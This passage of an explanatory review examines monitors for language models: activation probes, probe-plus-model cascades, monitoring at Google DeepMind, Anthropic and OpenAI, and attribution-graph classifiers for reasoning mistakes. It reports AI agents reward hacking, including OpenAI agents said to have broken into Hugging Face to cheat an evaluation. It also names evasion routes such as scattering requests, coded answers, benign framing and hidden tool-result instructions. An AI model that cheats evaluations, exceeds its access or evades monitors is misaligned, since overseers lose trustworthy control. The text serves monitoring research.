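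$$Z_{n+1} = Z_n + a_{n+1}, \qquad A_{n+1} = A_n + \frac{a_{n+1}}{Z_{n+1}} \left( v_{n+1} - A_n \right)$$

If the weighted average score is 1 and the weights so far add up to 9, a new token with a weight of 1 and a score of 5 raises the average by a tenth of the difference between 5 and 1, to 1.4. The probe can update the average this way without reprocessing the earlier tokens.

The designs behave differently as a text gets longer. A mean or attention score can fall again when harmless text follows a harmful passage, but a maximum cannot fall, so each additional token adds another chance of a false alarm.

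### Google DeepMind's test on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues compared how well these designs detected requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They deliberately made the test data differ from the training data, as real traffic would. They trained the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, but not on long prompts. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code from public repositories. To make the long attacks, the researchers put a harmful request before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

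They also asked Gemini models to classify the same requests. The weighted test error in the last column combines nine error rates and gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic.

| Classifier | False alarms on ordinary coding requests | False alarms on very long coding prompts | False alarms on harmless security conversations | Missed very long attacks | Missed attacks over several turns | Weighted test error |
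|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 8.20% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| EMA | 1.01% | 13.55% | 75.41% | 1.73% | 5.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.28% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 4.92% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Rolling means with attention (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 11.48% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
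| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.67% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 13.11% | 13.42% | 20.85% | 2.21% |

The linear mean probe missed almost all attacks in very long prompts. The EMA probe caught nearly all of them but also flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments missed 3.03% of the attacks in long prompts and raised far fewer false alarms than the EMA probe.

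Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better still but was 22 times as expensive. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit in the chips' memory, so the engineers had to keep moving data in and out. A probe that uses rolling means can learn from short prompts only and still work on long ones.

Kramár and colleagues write that one variant of the selected probe outperforms all the language models, but in their results its weighted error was 2.50%, higher than that of both Flash and Pro. The ranking depends on how much a missed attack counts. In an earlier analysis, they gave missed attacks a fifth of the weight, and the selected design had a lower error (0.88%) than Pro (0.94%) or Flash (1.32%). A company that cares mainly about false alarms could therefore prefer the probe even if it cost as much as the language models.

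The differences among the best probes are too small to name a winner. For each design, the researchers trained 100 probes from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest error on separate validation data. Selecting probes this way lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average. The design mattered more, with typical error ranging from 6.4% for the linear mean to 2.5% for the best design. When the researchers simulated repeating the whole selection, the selected probe beat the best design from an automated search in only 51% of the repeats.

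Kramár and colleagues also say plainly that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### A broader target

McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect high-stakes conversations, such as requests for medical or investment advice, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the training examples. The test data came from six outside datasets, including medical notes, mental health posts and records of models using software tools. The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of medium-sized language models prompted or fine-tuned for the task.

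The result looks weaker when only 1% of low-stakes conversations are allowed to set off an alarm. At that rate, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, and the best language model caught only 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The probes caught many more cases at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, but an operator could accept those rates only if an alarm led to nothing worse than a second check.

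Probes are easy to adapt to a particular service. Adding 32 labelled examples of the kind of data the probe would monitor improved it considerably, and with more examples it outperformed Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the prompted language models. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers did not fine-tune any language model on the same examples.

A probe can also take learned features as input. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that probes given each feature's highest value over the text performed better than probes given raw activations.

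### Ten million requests

If one request in 10,000 is an attack, as in the earlier illustration, ten million requests a day would include 1,000 attacks. The selected Gemini probe would catch 914 of them and raise about 70,000 false alarms, so only about 1.3% of its alarms would be for real attacks. At one minute per alarm, a person would need about 1,180 hours to review one day's alarms.

A higher threshold reduces false alarms, but most alarms would still be false. When Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks less weight, the same design flagged 0.21% of ordinary coding requests and missed 16.71% of short attacks. At those rates, the probe in the example would raise about 21,000 false alarms and catch 833 attacks, so 3.8% of its alarms would be genuine. For half of them to be genuine with 914 attacks caught, the probe could flag only one harmless request in 11,000. None of the classifiers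 in the Gemini study came close to that rate on ordinary coding requests.

### Passing doubtful cases on

A false alarm costs less if it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In a cascade, the probe scores every request and a language model judges only some of them. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } f \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < f < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } f \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

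Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower test error than Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. In one version, 8% of requests were sent on to Flash. The saving can be larger than that share suggests, because running Flash on a short request costs far less than running it on one with 900,000 tokens. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the lower cost is better established than the gain in accuracy. Using Flash more often than in the best setting made the results worse, because Flash's wrong answers then replaced correct ones from the probe.

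McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit with a different rule. They ranked all conversations by probe score, sent those nearest the middle of the ranking to a language model, and averaged its score with the probe's. A cascade that used a fine-tuned 8-billion-weight Llama model on 40% of conversations did as well as running that model on all of them. Even a fine-tuned model with one billion weights, which did worse than the probe on its own, improved the result, so the two must make different mistakes. The cascade did almost as well as the strongest language model, Llama 3.3 70B, using a fraction of the compute.

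A real service would need to change their rule. Half of the conversations in each test set were high-stakes, so the probe's least confident scores were in the middle of the ranking. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, nearly everything around the middle is harmless, and the least confident scores are close to the top.

A cascade also misses any attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold, because the language model never receives it. An operator therefore has to set that threshold low enough to catch almost every attack and accept many false alarms at the first stage.

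### Cascades in use

Anthropic built a cascade of this kind to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its development. An earlier system checked questions and answers separately, increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic. Attackers could get past it by scattering a harmful request through a longer text or by having the model answer in coded language. The researchers therefore had one classifier read each answer together with its question. Attackers then found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt, but the checks required about 50% more computation.

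To reduce the cost, the researchers first used a smaller language model to screen traffic and pass about 10% of it to the stronger classifier. Together with newer models and other optimisations, this cut the system's cost by a factor of 5.4. The small model accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost because it still had to process all the traffic. A probe can do the same screening using activations that already exist.

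Training a probe to judge answers in progress raises a problem with the labels. A label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful answer may begin with several harmless sentences, and a probe that learns to flag all of its tokens will also flag innocent answers that begin the same way. Cunningham and colleagues use a training loss that puts more weight on the tokens that matter most for the verdict. They also average the probe's score over the last M tokens:

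$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{k=0}^{M-1} \left( W^{\top} \psi_{t-k} + b \right)$$

Here $\psi$ is the activations at a token, which can come from several layers, and $W$ and $b$ are the learned weights and constant. As with the rolling mean, one stray token can't make the monitor flag a whole answer.

In the final system, a linear probe screens all traffic, and the second stage combines a probe with a separate language model classifier. The system uses less than a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier that read everything, and an eighth as much as the cascade without probes. In a shadow deployment, where the system scored real traffic without acting on it, it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system, and none found a method that got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

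Anthropic ran these tests itself, and the flag rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed in real traffic. But the rate is far below that of the Gemini probe alone. It would produce 5,000 alarms a day on the ten million requests in the example. If 1,000 of those requests were attacks, at most one alarm in five would be genuine, but reviewers could plausibly handle 5,000 a day. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic already uses probes to flag trouble before an answer reaches the user.

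OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that monitors internal traffic for unauthorised behaviour by the company's models, with activation probes as "Layer 0". Above the probes are a model that reviews what they flag, an agent that investigates further, and a final layer of automated investigation before people respond. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI sets the probes to flag too much rather than too little, and also sends on a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. Training runs of the most advanced models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model.

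The random sample gives OpenAI some chance to discover what its probes miss, which it could never do with a cascade alone. But random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare events. In the example with ten million requests, a 5% sample of the unflagged traffic would contain nearly 500,000 requests but only about four of the 86 attacks that the probe missed. Sampling works better for internal traffic, where there is less to review and each incident may matter more.

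### Alarms for agents

An agent works through a task in many steps, such as reading files, running code and sending messages. If a probe scores each step, a harmless task offers many chances for a false alarm. With a false positive rate p per step and n independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23% over five steps, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. Steps in the same task usually resemble each other, so the true chance may be lower, but it can't fall below 5%. To keep false alarms to 5% of ten-step tasks, an operator who assumes independence would need a false alarm rate of at most about 0.5% per step.

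Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether good probe scores lead to usable alarms. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in the results of an agent's tools. Gao had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each case ten times. The probe scored the model's activations just after the model received the hidden instructions, to predict whether the model would follow them.

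The probe reached an AUROC of 0.92. Gao had fixed a threshold in advance to limit false alarms to 5% of safe attempts, but at that threshold the probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent had carried out the instructions at least once. With thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%, a monitor using activations gave false alarms in 18.7% of cases, and one that also used visible information did so in 20.0%.

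The test is small, and Gao treats it as inconclusive because it had fewer than the planned minimum of 40 positive cases. Ten attempts per case is also a deliberately hard setting that doesn't represent an agent running once. Results were better on the high-stakes benchmark from McKenzie and colleagues, where a monitor that combined activations with visible information caught 64.2% of positive cases at the 5% threshold. But even there, the AUROC of 0.957 made the alarm look better than it was.

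Choosing the threshold is part of the difficulty. Suppose an operator sets it at the highest score among m harmless tasks. If the true false alarm rate at that threshold were above 5%, the chance that all m tasks would score at or below it would be less than $0.95^m$. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 5%, the operator needs that chance to be at most 5%, which takes 59 independent tasks. In another of Gao's tests, on a benchmark of web tasks, only 23 harmless tasks were available. Even a 10% limit takes 29, so Gao set no threshold.

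By the same calculation, a limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 independent harmless cases. A large chatbot service could easily collect that many, but a company with a new kind of agent might not be able to. The guarantee holds only while future tasks resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and it covers false alarms but not missed attacks.

Goodfire has applied probes to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by finding the answer key to a test. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 to find out how they could cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire found a clear signal in models' activations that accompanies reward hacking, and built probes to detect it in real time, which could raise an alarm while an agent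 is still working. Gao's results suggest that the usefulness of such probes would depend on how often they raised false alarms, counted over whole tasks.

### What a score leaves out

A high score doesn't show whether the probe has detected the harm itself or something that usually comes with it. McKenzie and colleagues gave their probe a message from someone who had used the emergency exit to collect a food delivery and worried that this was very wrong. The probe classified the message as high-stakes, but no longer did so when they removed the word "emergency". They had tried to prevent such mistakes by filtering out training examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label correctly, but some of the association between the word and high stakes remained.

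Some words lower the score instead. Prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering" could get past the probe, as could a harmful request at the end of a harmless one about a holiday in Barcelona. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe may have learned to match what GPT-4o labels as high-stakes, including any mistakes. Agreement with human labels on a sample makes this less worrying, but testing on data labelled by the same model can't rule it out.

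Goodfire's title makes a stronger claim than its probes can support. A signal that accompanies reward hacking is enough for an alarm, but it could reflect awareness of cheating, the difficulty of a task, or a search for shortcuts. Researchers would have to change the signal in the model and observe what happens to determine which it reflects.

A probe gets no information from activations that the text lacks, because the input text determines a fixed model's activations. Gao points out that a perfect classifier with all of that text could therefore do at least as well as any probe. But the model has already turned the text into a form from which a small probe can pick out harmful requests. As a result, a probe takes little compute to run and is often accurate, but its success is not evidence that it has found a hidden intention.

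An operator can partly explain an attention probe's score by looking up which tokens received the most weight. In one example from McKenzie and colleagues, the word "jammer" in a request scored as high-stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the request as low-stakes. An operator who saw those weights could understand the mistake and add similar examples to the training data. However, the weights describe only the probe, not what the monitored model did with "jammer".

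## Can a classifier detect failures from the attribution graph itself?

An expert can take hours to read an attribution graph, but software can reduce it to several dozen numbers, such as how many nodes it has. If these numbers differ between failures and successes, a classifier could tell the two apart without anyone reading the graph.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2026) built an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and trained a classifier to predict from the graph whether the step was wrong. They released the method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), in October 2025 and revised the paper, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, in February 2026.

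### From a graph to a list of numbers

Zhao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct solve three kinds of problem step by step. Two were arithmetic expressions, such as 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), and Boolean expressions, which combine "true" and "false" using "and", "or" and "not". The third was school maths word problems from the GSM8K dataset. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether each step was right. A program also checked the arithmetic and Boolean steps, and the researchers kept only those on which the two agreed. They also dropped everything after the first mistake, because it is unclear whether a correct calculation that uses a wrong number from an earlier step counts as right. These choices make the labels cleaner, but they also make the test easier than real use, where a monitor has to score the doubtful steps too.

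The researchers trained a separate transcoder for each of the model's 32 MLP layers, with 131,072 features per layer and at most 128 of them active at each token. They built a graph at the last token of each step, pruned it to the parts with about 80% of the influence, and calculated three families of statistics:

| Family | Examples |
|---|---|
| Global | Number of active features, number of nodes left after pruning, probability of the likeliest next token, how evenly probability is spread over the possible next tokens |
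| Node influence and activation | Average influence of the nodes, influence of the error nodes, average and highest feature activation, number of active features in each layer |
| Shape | Density, number of disconnected parts, whether a few nodes act as hubs, length of the shortest path from an input token to the output |

Density is the share of possible edges that the graph actually has. With |V| nodes and |E| edges, it is

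$$\rho = \frac{|E|}{|V|\,(|V|-1)}$$

so a graph with 50 nodes and 490 edges has a density of 0.2. None of the statistics depends on what a feature means. A graph full of multiplication features and a graph full of features for Polish surnames could produce the same list.

The classifier uses gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier trees left.

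A graph at the last token of a step explains what the model is about to write next, by which point any mistake in the step is already in the text. Zhao and colleagues also tried graphs at the end of the previous step, before the model had made the mistake. On arithmetic, using the earlier graph lowered AUROC from 92.47 to 85.95 (on a 100-point scale, where 50 is guessing). On GSM8K, AUROC hardly changed, at 70.17 for the later graph and 70.32 for the earlier one. They report a clear and consistent advantage for the later graph, but it did better in only five of their nine comparisons. The earlier graph would be more useful to a monitor, which could raise an alarm before the mistake appears.

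### Results on three tasks

Zhao and colleagues compared CRV with ten other methods. Some calculate the model's confidence from its next-token scores, some measure how activations change from layer to layer, and two are trained activation probes.

| | Arithmetic | Boolean logic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of steps that are wrong | 1.2% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, CRV | 92.47 | 75.87 | 70.17 |
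| AUROC, best other method | 76.45 | 58.81 | 62.55 |
| AUROC, linear probe | 54.22 | 52.91 | 55.86 |
| False positive rate at 95% detection, CRV | 37.09% | 79.17% | 79.61% |
| False positive rate at 95% detection, best other method | 63.33% | 88.42% | 86.34% |

CRV did better than every other method on every task, by a large margin on arithmetic. A graph's statistics clearly carry some information about whether the step was right.

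CRV would be hard to use as an alarm, though. Out of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 would be wrong. A threshold set to catch 95% of these would flag 114 of them along with about 3,660 correct steps, so one alarm in 33 would be genuine. On GSM8K, about one alarm in 13 would be genuine, only slightly better than the one in 15 from flagging steps at random. A stricter threshold makes a larger share of alarms genuine but misses more mistakes. Averaged over all detection rates, 29% of CRV's alarms on arithmetic and 14% on GSM8K would be genuine.

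The Boolean result is also less certain than the others. Only 0.2% of the Boolean steps are wrong, and the test used a fifth of the data, so the score depends on about 50 mistakes. For GSM8K, the labels come from the judging model alone. When four of the researchers labelled a sample of arithmetic and Boolean steps by hand, their labels matched the judge's on 84.1% of steps and each other's on 87.3%. Some of CRV's errors on GSM8K may therefore be errors in the labels.

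### Training on one task, testing on another

A company can't train a monitor on every kind of failure in advance. Zhao and colleagues tested how far CRV carries over by training it on one task and testing it on the others:

| Trained on | AUROC on arithmetic | AUROC on Boolean logic | AUROC on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.47 | 61.58 | 57.04 |
| Boolean logic | 69.59 | 75.87 | 44.37 |
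| GSM8K | 55.11 | 45.77 | 70.17 |
| All three | 90.51 | 65.18 | 70.62 |
| Best other method | 76.45 | 58.81 | 62.55 |

The classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.04 on GSM8K, worse than a simple confidence measure that needs no training, even though GSM8K problems consist largely of arithmetic. Two of the scores for classifiers tested on a different task from the one they were trained on are below 50, which means they gave correct steps higher error scores than wrong ones more often than not.

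Training on all three tasks together restored most of the accuracy. The combined classifier almost matched the specialist on arithmetic and slightly beat it on GSM8K, but lost more than ten points on Boolean logic. One classifier can evidently learn several kinds of mistake. But the combined classifier was trained on every task in the test, so this doesn't show that more varied training would help with a new task. Training on two tasks and testing on the third would have been a better test of that.

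### Were the probes too weak?

The trained probes scored between 53 and 56, barely above guessing. There are good reasons not to take these scores at face value, as evidence that activations contain almost no information about whether a step is right and that only a graph can extract it.

One comes from the same results, where the best alternative on arithmetic was energy, a fixed formula applied to the model's scores for all possible next tokens. It reached 76.45. The model computes those scores from its final activations at the last token of the step, so those activations must contain at least that much information about mistakes, but the trained probes missed it.

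The probes' design may explain why. Each probe's input was the activations at one layer, averaged over a step. Averaging dilutes the signal from the one token where the mistake occurs, as it did with short attacks in Google DeepMind's tests. On Boolean logic and GSM8K, the probes worked best at layer 0, where activations represent each token without any context, so a probe can learn little more than which words a step contains. The probes also had 4,096 inputs and few examples of mistakes to learn from, roughly 200 in the Boolean training data. CRV's classifier had several dozen inputs, drawn from all layers.

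Zhao and colleagues tried a probe on the last token alone, and it did slightly worse. They also replaced gradient boosting with logistic regression, which is as simple as a linear probe. Trained on the graph statistics, it scored 89.5 on arithmetic, 76.4 on Boolean logic and 73.8 on GSM8K. CRV's lead therefore comes from its inputs rather than from a more complex classifier.

Every graph statistic is computed from the model's activations and fixed weights, so a good enough classifier with access to the activations could in principle match CRV. I expect an attention probe, or a probe that reads several layers, to close part of the gap, but nobody has measured how much. The fairest comparison would train the same gradient boosting classifier on the transcoder activations without the edges.

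### Does the shape of the graph matter?

Zhao and colleagues removed one family of statistics at a time and trained the classifier again on arithmetic:

| Statistics | AUROC | False positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| All three families | 92.47 | 37.09% |
| Without node influence and activation | 88.31 | 49.07% |
| Without global statistics | 89.62 | 44.54% |
| Without shape | 90.89 | 39.19% |

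Removing information about the graph's shape made the least difference, and CRV without it was still 14 points ahead of the best alternative. Much of the signal seems to come from which layers the active features are in, how active they are and how confident the model is, rather than from how the nodes connect.

The families of statistics overlap, so removing one understates what it could do alone. A classifier without the shape statistics still needs a graph, because node influence also comes from tracing edges. Other statistics in the same family as node influence, such as the highest activation, need only the transcoders. Testing a classifier that used only those would show whether tracing is necessary, but Zhao and colleagues grouped them with node influence.

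The classifier may also have picked up a simpler signal, the length of the text. With at most 128 active features per layer at each token, the total number of active features is roughly proportional to the length of the text so far. This total is one of the five statistics that Zhao and colleagues single out as differing between correct and wrong steps. Llama also made more mistakes on longer problems, solving 94.83% of arithmetic problems with three operators but only 52.8% of those with ten. CRV kept its lead when the researchers compared only problems with the same number of operators, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. But later steps in the same problem also have more text before them, and the comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses only the length of the text and the position of the step.

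The distribution of the statistics also makes them less promising as an alarm. When the researchers plotted all the steps in two dimensions, the wrong ones formed a dense group inside the wider spread of correct ones. They interpret many mistakes as near misses that look like valid steps. Some correct steps lay in a region with no mistakes, so the statistics are better for confirming that a step is correct than for showing that it is wrong.

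### Correcting a mistake

Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14 instead of adding 7 first. CRV flagged the second step. The researchers used the statistics that contributed most to the alarm to find a highly active feature in the last layer, which they associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the model again, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

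In another case, the model evaluated −(5 + (4 × 9)) as −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made the model multiply 41 by −1 and give the correct answer, −41.

Zhao and colleagues take the two repairs as evidence that the patterns CRV detects help cause the mistakes. The repairs show that these features affected the output. But a feature in the last layer acts on the output almost directly, so switching off a multiplication feature there should make the model less likely to write a multiplication, whatever caused the mistake. The repairs also don't test the graph's density or its number of nodes, which are the kind of pattern the classifier uses. People chose the feature in each case knowing the right answer. The researchers call this a proof of concept and don't report how often such a repair fails or makes a correct step wrong.

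### Lines of code

*CodeCircuit* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to computer code. The team includes CRV's lead author, so this is not an independent check of the earlier work. They had Gemma 2 2B write short programs in Python, Java and C++, built a graph for each line, and trained a gradient boosting classifier to find incorrect lines.

| | Python | Java | C++ |
|---|---|---|---|
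| AUROC, graph classifier | 79.89 | 68.06 | 72.21 |
| AUROC, best other method | 51.42 | 57.52 | 59.07 |
| AUROC, best graph classifier trained on another language | 55.42 | 62.15 | 59.33 |
| False positive rate at 95% detection, graph classifier | 77.84% | 79.66% | 80.51% |

The results resemble CRV's. The graph classifier beats the other methods, but to catch 95% of wrong lines it must also flag more than three quarters of correct ones. A classifier trained on Java scored only 55.42 on Python, compared with 79.89 for one trained on Python, although He and colleagues describe the transfer between languages as robust. Their transfer comparison also uses a weak baseline, the probability of the most likely token. On C++, the classifier trained on Java beats the best other method by only 0.26 points, and the one trained on Python scores below that method.

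One of their statistics compares the influence of error nodes with the influence of features:

$$\eta = \frac{\sum_{\text{errors}} |w|}{\sum_{\text{features}} |w|}$$

The sums run over all edges leaving the error nodes and the feature nodes, and w is the strength of an edge. He and colleagues interpret a high ratio as a sign that the model relies on opaque shortcuts. But the ratio also rises when the transcoder reconstructs an unusual text badly, even if the model handles that text well.

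The evidence is weaker than CRV's in two ways. The comparison includes no trained activation probe, so we can't tell whether a graph works better than a monitor that takes little compute. GPT-4o also labeled each line by reading it, so the classifier may partly have learned to predict GPT-4o's judgments instead of actual errors. The classifier's AUROC on Python rose from about 80 to nearly 92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. He et al. attribute the rise to richer activations in longer programs, but a classifier that uses text length could show the same trend.

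They also repeated the repair experiment on a binary search in which the model had written a line that could make the program loop forever. Switching off one feature in the middle layers led the model to write the correct line.

### Failures on realistic benchmarks

Arithmetic expressions and short programs are tidier than what users ask of a model. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies failures on four standard benchmarks, which cover instruction following, maths, coding, and agent tasks that averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

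Each node in their graphs, which don't use transcoders, stands for all the activations at one token and layer. The method takes the difference between the model's scores for a wrong token and a correct alternative, then divides it among the activations that contributed to it, one layer at a time. Analysts therefore have to know that the output is wrong, and what would have been right, before they can build a graph. Even then, the researchers found a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% of failures on the agent benchmark and 41% on the maths one, partly because they required that swapping in the correct token put the model back on track.

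For most of the failures that could be analysed in three of the benchmarks, a map of which input words had pushed the model towards the wrong token was enough, without the graph. For example, a small Qwen3 model used a comma after an instruction not to use any, and the word "commas" had done little to push it away from that choice. In a larger model, the word had a clear effect. Many of the maths failures remained unexplained even with a graph.

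Tan and colleagues then looked for types of failure in the structure of 23 graphs. A clustering algorithm sorted the graphs into groups of 13, 3 and 7 by how the preference for the wrong token built up over the layers. Real types of failure should also differ in other ways, such as how much of the preference came from the surrounding text, but these groups did not. Grouping the graphs by where the preference came from gave a division that matched the first no better than chance, with an agreement score of −0.004, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The researchers conclude that the graphs have no cleanly separable clusters along any single structural dimension.

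This is a warning about sorting failures automatically, but it doesn't contradict CRV. All 23 graphs came from failures, so we can't tell from them whether failures differ from successes. The sample is also small, and the graphs are coarser than CRV's. Tan and colleagues also found that in nearly all the cases the decisive changes came in the last quarter or so of the model's layers, but the same could be true when the model is right.

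All three studies test for mistakes. None tests harmful requests or deception, where the model may be performing its chosen task without error. CRV transferred poorly between two kinds of maths, so there is little reason to expect its statistics to detect harmful requests or deception without new training.

### What a graph costs

Building a graph takes one backward pass through the model for every node whose incoming edges a researcher wants. According to Ameisen and colleagues, these passes account for most of the computation, which grows in proportion to the number of active features. Their largest CLT for Haiku has 235 active features per token, so a 1,000-token prompt has about 235,000 feature nodes and needs about as many backward passes. Even if each pass took only a tenth as much computation as reading the prompt, building the complete graph would take about 23,500 times as much.

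Memory use grows even faster. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, and never from a later token to an earlier one, so about a quarter of all pairs of features can have an edge, which is roughly 14 billion possible edges. Stored as a full matrix with two bytes per entry, the graph would take up 110 gigabytes. Hanna and colleagues warn that this matrix becomes "prohibitively large" on long inputs.

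Researchers therefore build only part of the graph. The software starts at the output, finds the edges into the most influential nodes, moves on to the nodes that feed those, and stops at a fixed number of features. The documentation for Hanna and colleagues' *circuit-tracer* gives a default limit of 7,500 features in batches of 256, or about 30 batches. Zhao and colleagues set the limit at 4,096 features in batches of 16, or about 256 batches for every step of reasoning. Their transcoders allow 4,096 active features at each token, so a text of 200 tokens could have 819,000 active features, and the graph would include one in 200.

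Partial graphs of short prompts are fast enough for research. According to Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate them, a graph takes a few seconds. If that means five seconds on one machine, generating one graph for each of ten million requests a day would require about 580 machines running continuously. A monitor would need more than one graph per request, since each graph covers only one output token.

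Tracing takes much longer on longer prompts. On an 8-billion-parameter model running on one high-end chip, Tan and colleagues' method took 0.32 seconds for 252 tokens, 3 seconds for 754 and 13 seconds for 1,508. Doubling the length from 754 to 1,508 tokens more than quadrupled the time, even though their graphs have far fewer nodes than graphs of features.

The transcoders add computation and memory use even before any tracing. Those in the CRV study have 34 billion weights in total, about four times as many as the model itself. Working out which features are active takes about 17 billion multiplications per token, twice as many as the model's own processing. *circuit-tracer* saves memory by keeping half of each transcoder on disk until it is needed, which is practical for research but would slow a service down. Each model also needs its own transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that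 training a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on a high-end chip. A company could afford that once per model, so the computation needed for each request is the bigger obstacle.

### Reusing edges

A monitor that follows an answer as the model writes it wouldn't have to rebuild the whole graph at each token. In a model that generates text from left to right, a new token doesn't change the activations, attention patterns or normalisation denominators at earlier tokens, so every edge between two earlier nodes keeps the same strength. The monitor would only need to add the edges into the new token's features and into the new output.

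Building a complete graph from scratch at each of 1,000 tokens would take about 118 million backward passes, while adding only the new edges would take about 235,000. That is still 235 backward passes for every token the model writes, each running back through the whole text so far, whereas a probe needs no backward passes.

Influence can't be reused in the same way, because it depends on the output. The statistics that CRV uses come from a pruned graph, and a node that hardly mattered for one token may be decisive for the next. A monitor would have to recalculate every node's influence and prune the graph again at each token. It would also need to store the complete graph, because if it saved memory by building only the part that mattered for earlier outputs, it would often lack edges needed for the next one.

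Reuse therefore reduces the compute the method needs, but it still needs far more than a probe. Zhao and colleagues say CRV takes orders of magnitude more compute than methods that read outputs or activations, and they describe it as a scientific tool, "not as a scalable, real-time verifier for production systems".

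## Does an explanation of one prompt hold for other prompts?

The graph classifiers that Zhao and colleagues trained did poorly on new tasks, perhaps because their statistics leave out what the features mean. Pooling graphs from many prompts keeps that information. If a researcher traced a hundred refusals of weapons requests and found the same features connected in the same way in every graph, a monitor could look for that pattern in requests that nobody has traced. But the researcher would first have to match nodes across the graphs, which is difficult.

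### Twelve prompts that end in "during"

Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and checked whether any feature was active on all twelve, as a general feature for saying "during" would be. Each feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features seemed to become narrower as the CLT grew. Larger CLTs also leave fewer errors, so a graph that explains one prompt better may have less in common with graphs for other prompts.

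Researchers call this feature splitting. A large dictionary might have separate features for "during" in history books, sports reports and medical advice, since each can reconstruct its own context more accurately than one general feature could. A related problem is feature absorption, where a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities that stays inactive for New York and Los Angeles. An analyst who traced prompts about Chicago, Boston and Denver would label it "US cities" and have no reason to suspect exceptions. A monitor that relied on that label would miss mentions of New York and Los Angeles.

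Token positions also make it hard to match nodes between prompts. A node is a feature at one particular token, so an extra word at the start of a prompt shifts every node after it. Ignoring positions solves this but loses information, such as which of two people in a story a feature refers to.

### Grouping features

Analysts work around splitting by grouping features into supernodes, such as the three "Digital" features in the acronym graph. Ameisen and colleagues choose the grouping to suit the claim they are making, sometimes combining features that are active in similar contexts and sometimes features with similar connections. They also tried clustering algorithms, but none produced all the groupings they needed.

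Grouping features by hand is slow, probably loses information, and makes it hard to test whether a mechanism generalises. For example, a "say during" supernode might contain features 1 and 2 on one prompt and features 3 and 4 on another. Concluding that the mechanism is the same on both prompts then relies on the analyst's judgement that the four features belong together.

Language models can now do much of this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, describe each feature from five texts that activated it and the output tokens it promoted or suppressed. GPT-5 mini then grouped the 50 most influential features by their descriptions, assigned the rest to these groups in batches, and merged or dropped groups in a final pass.

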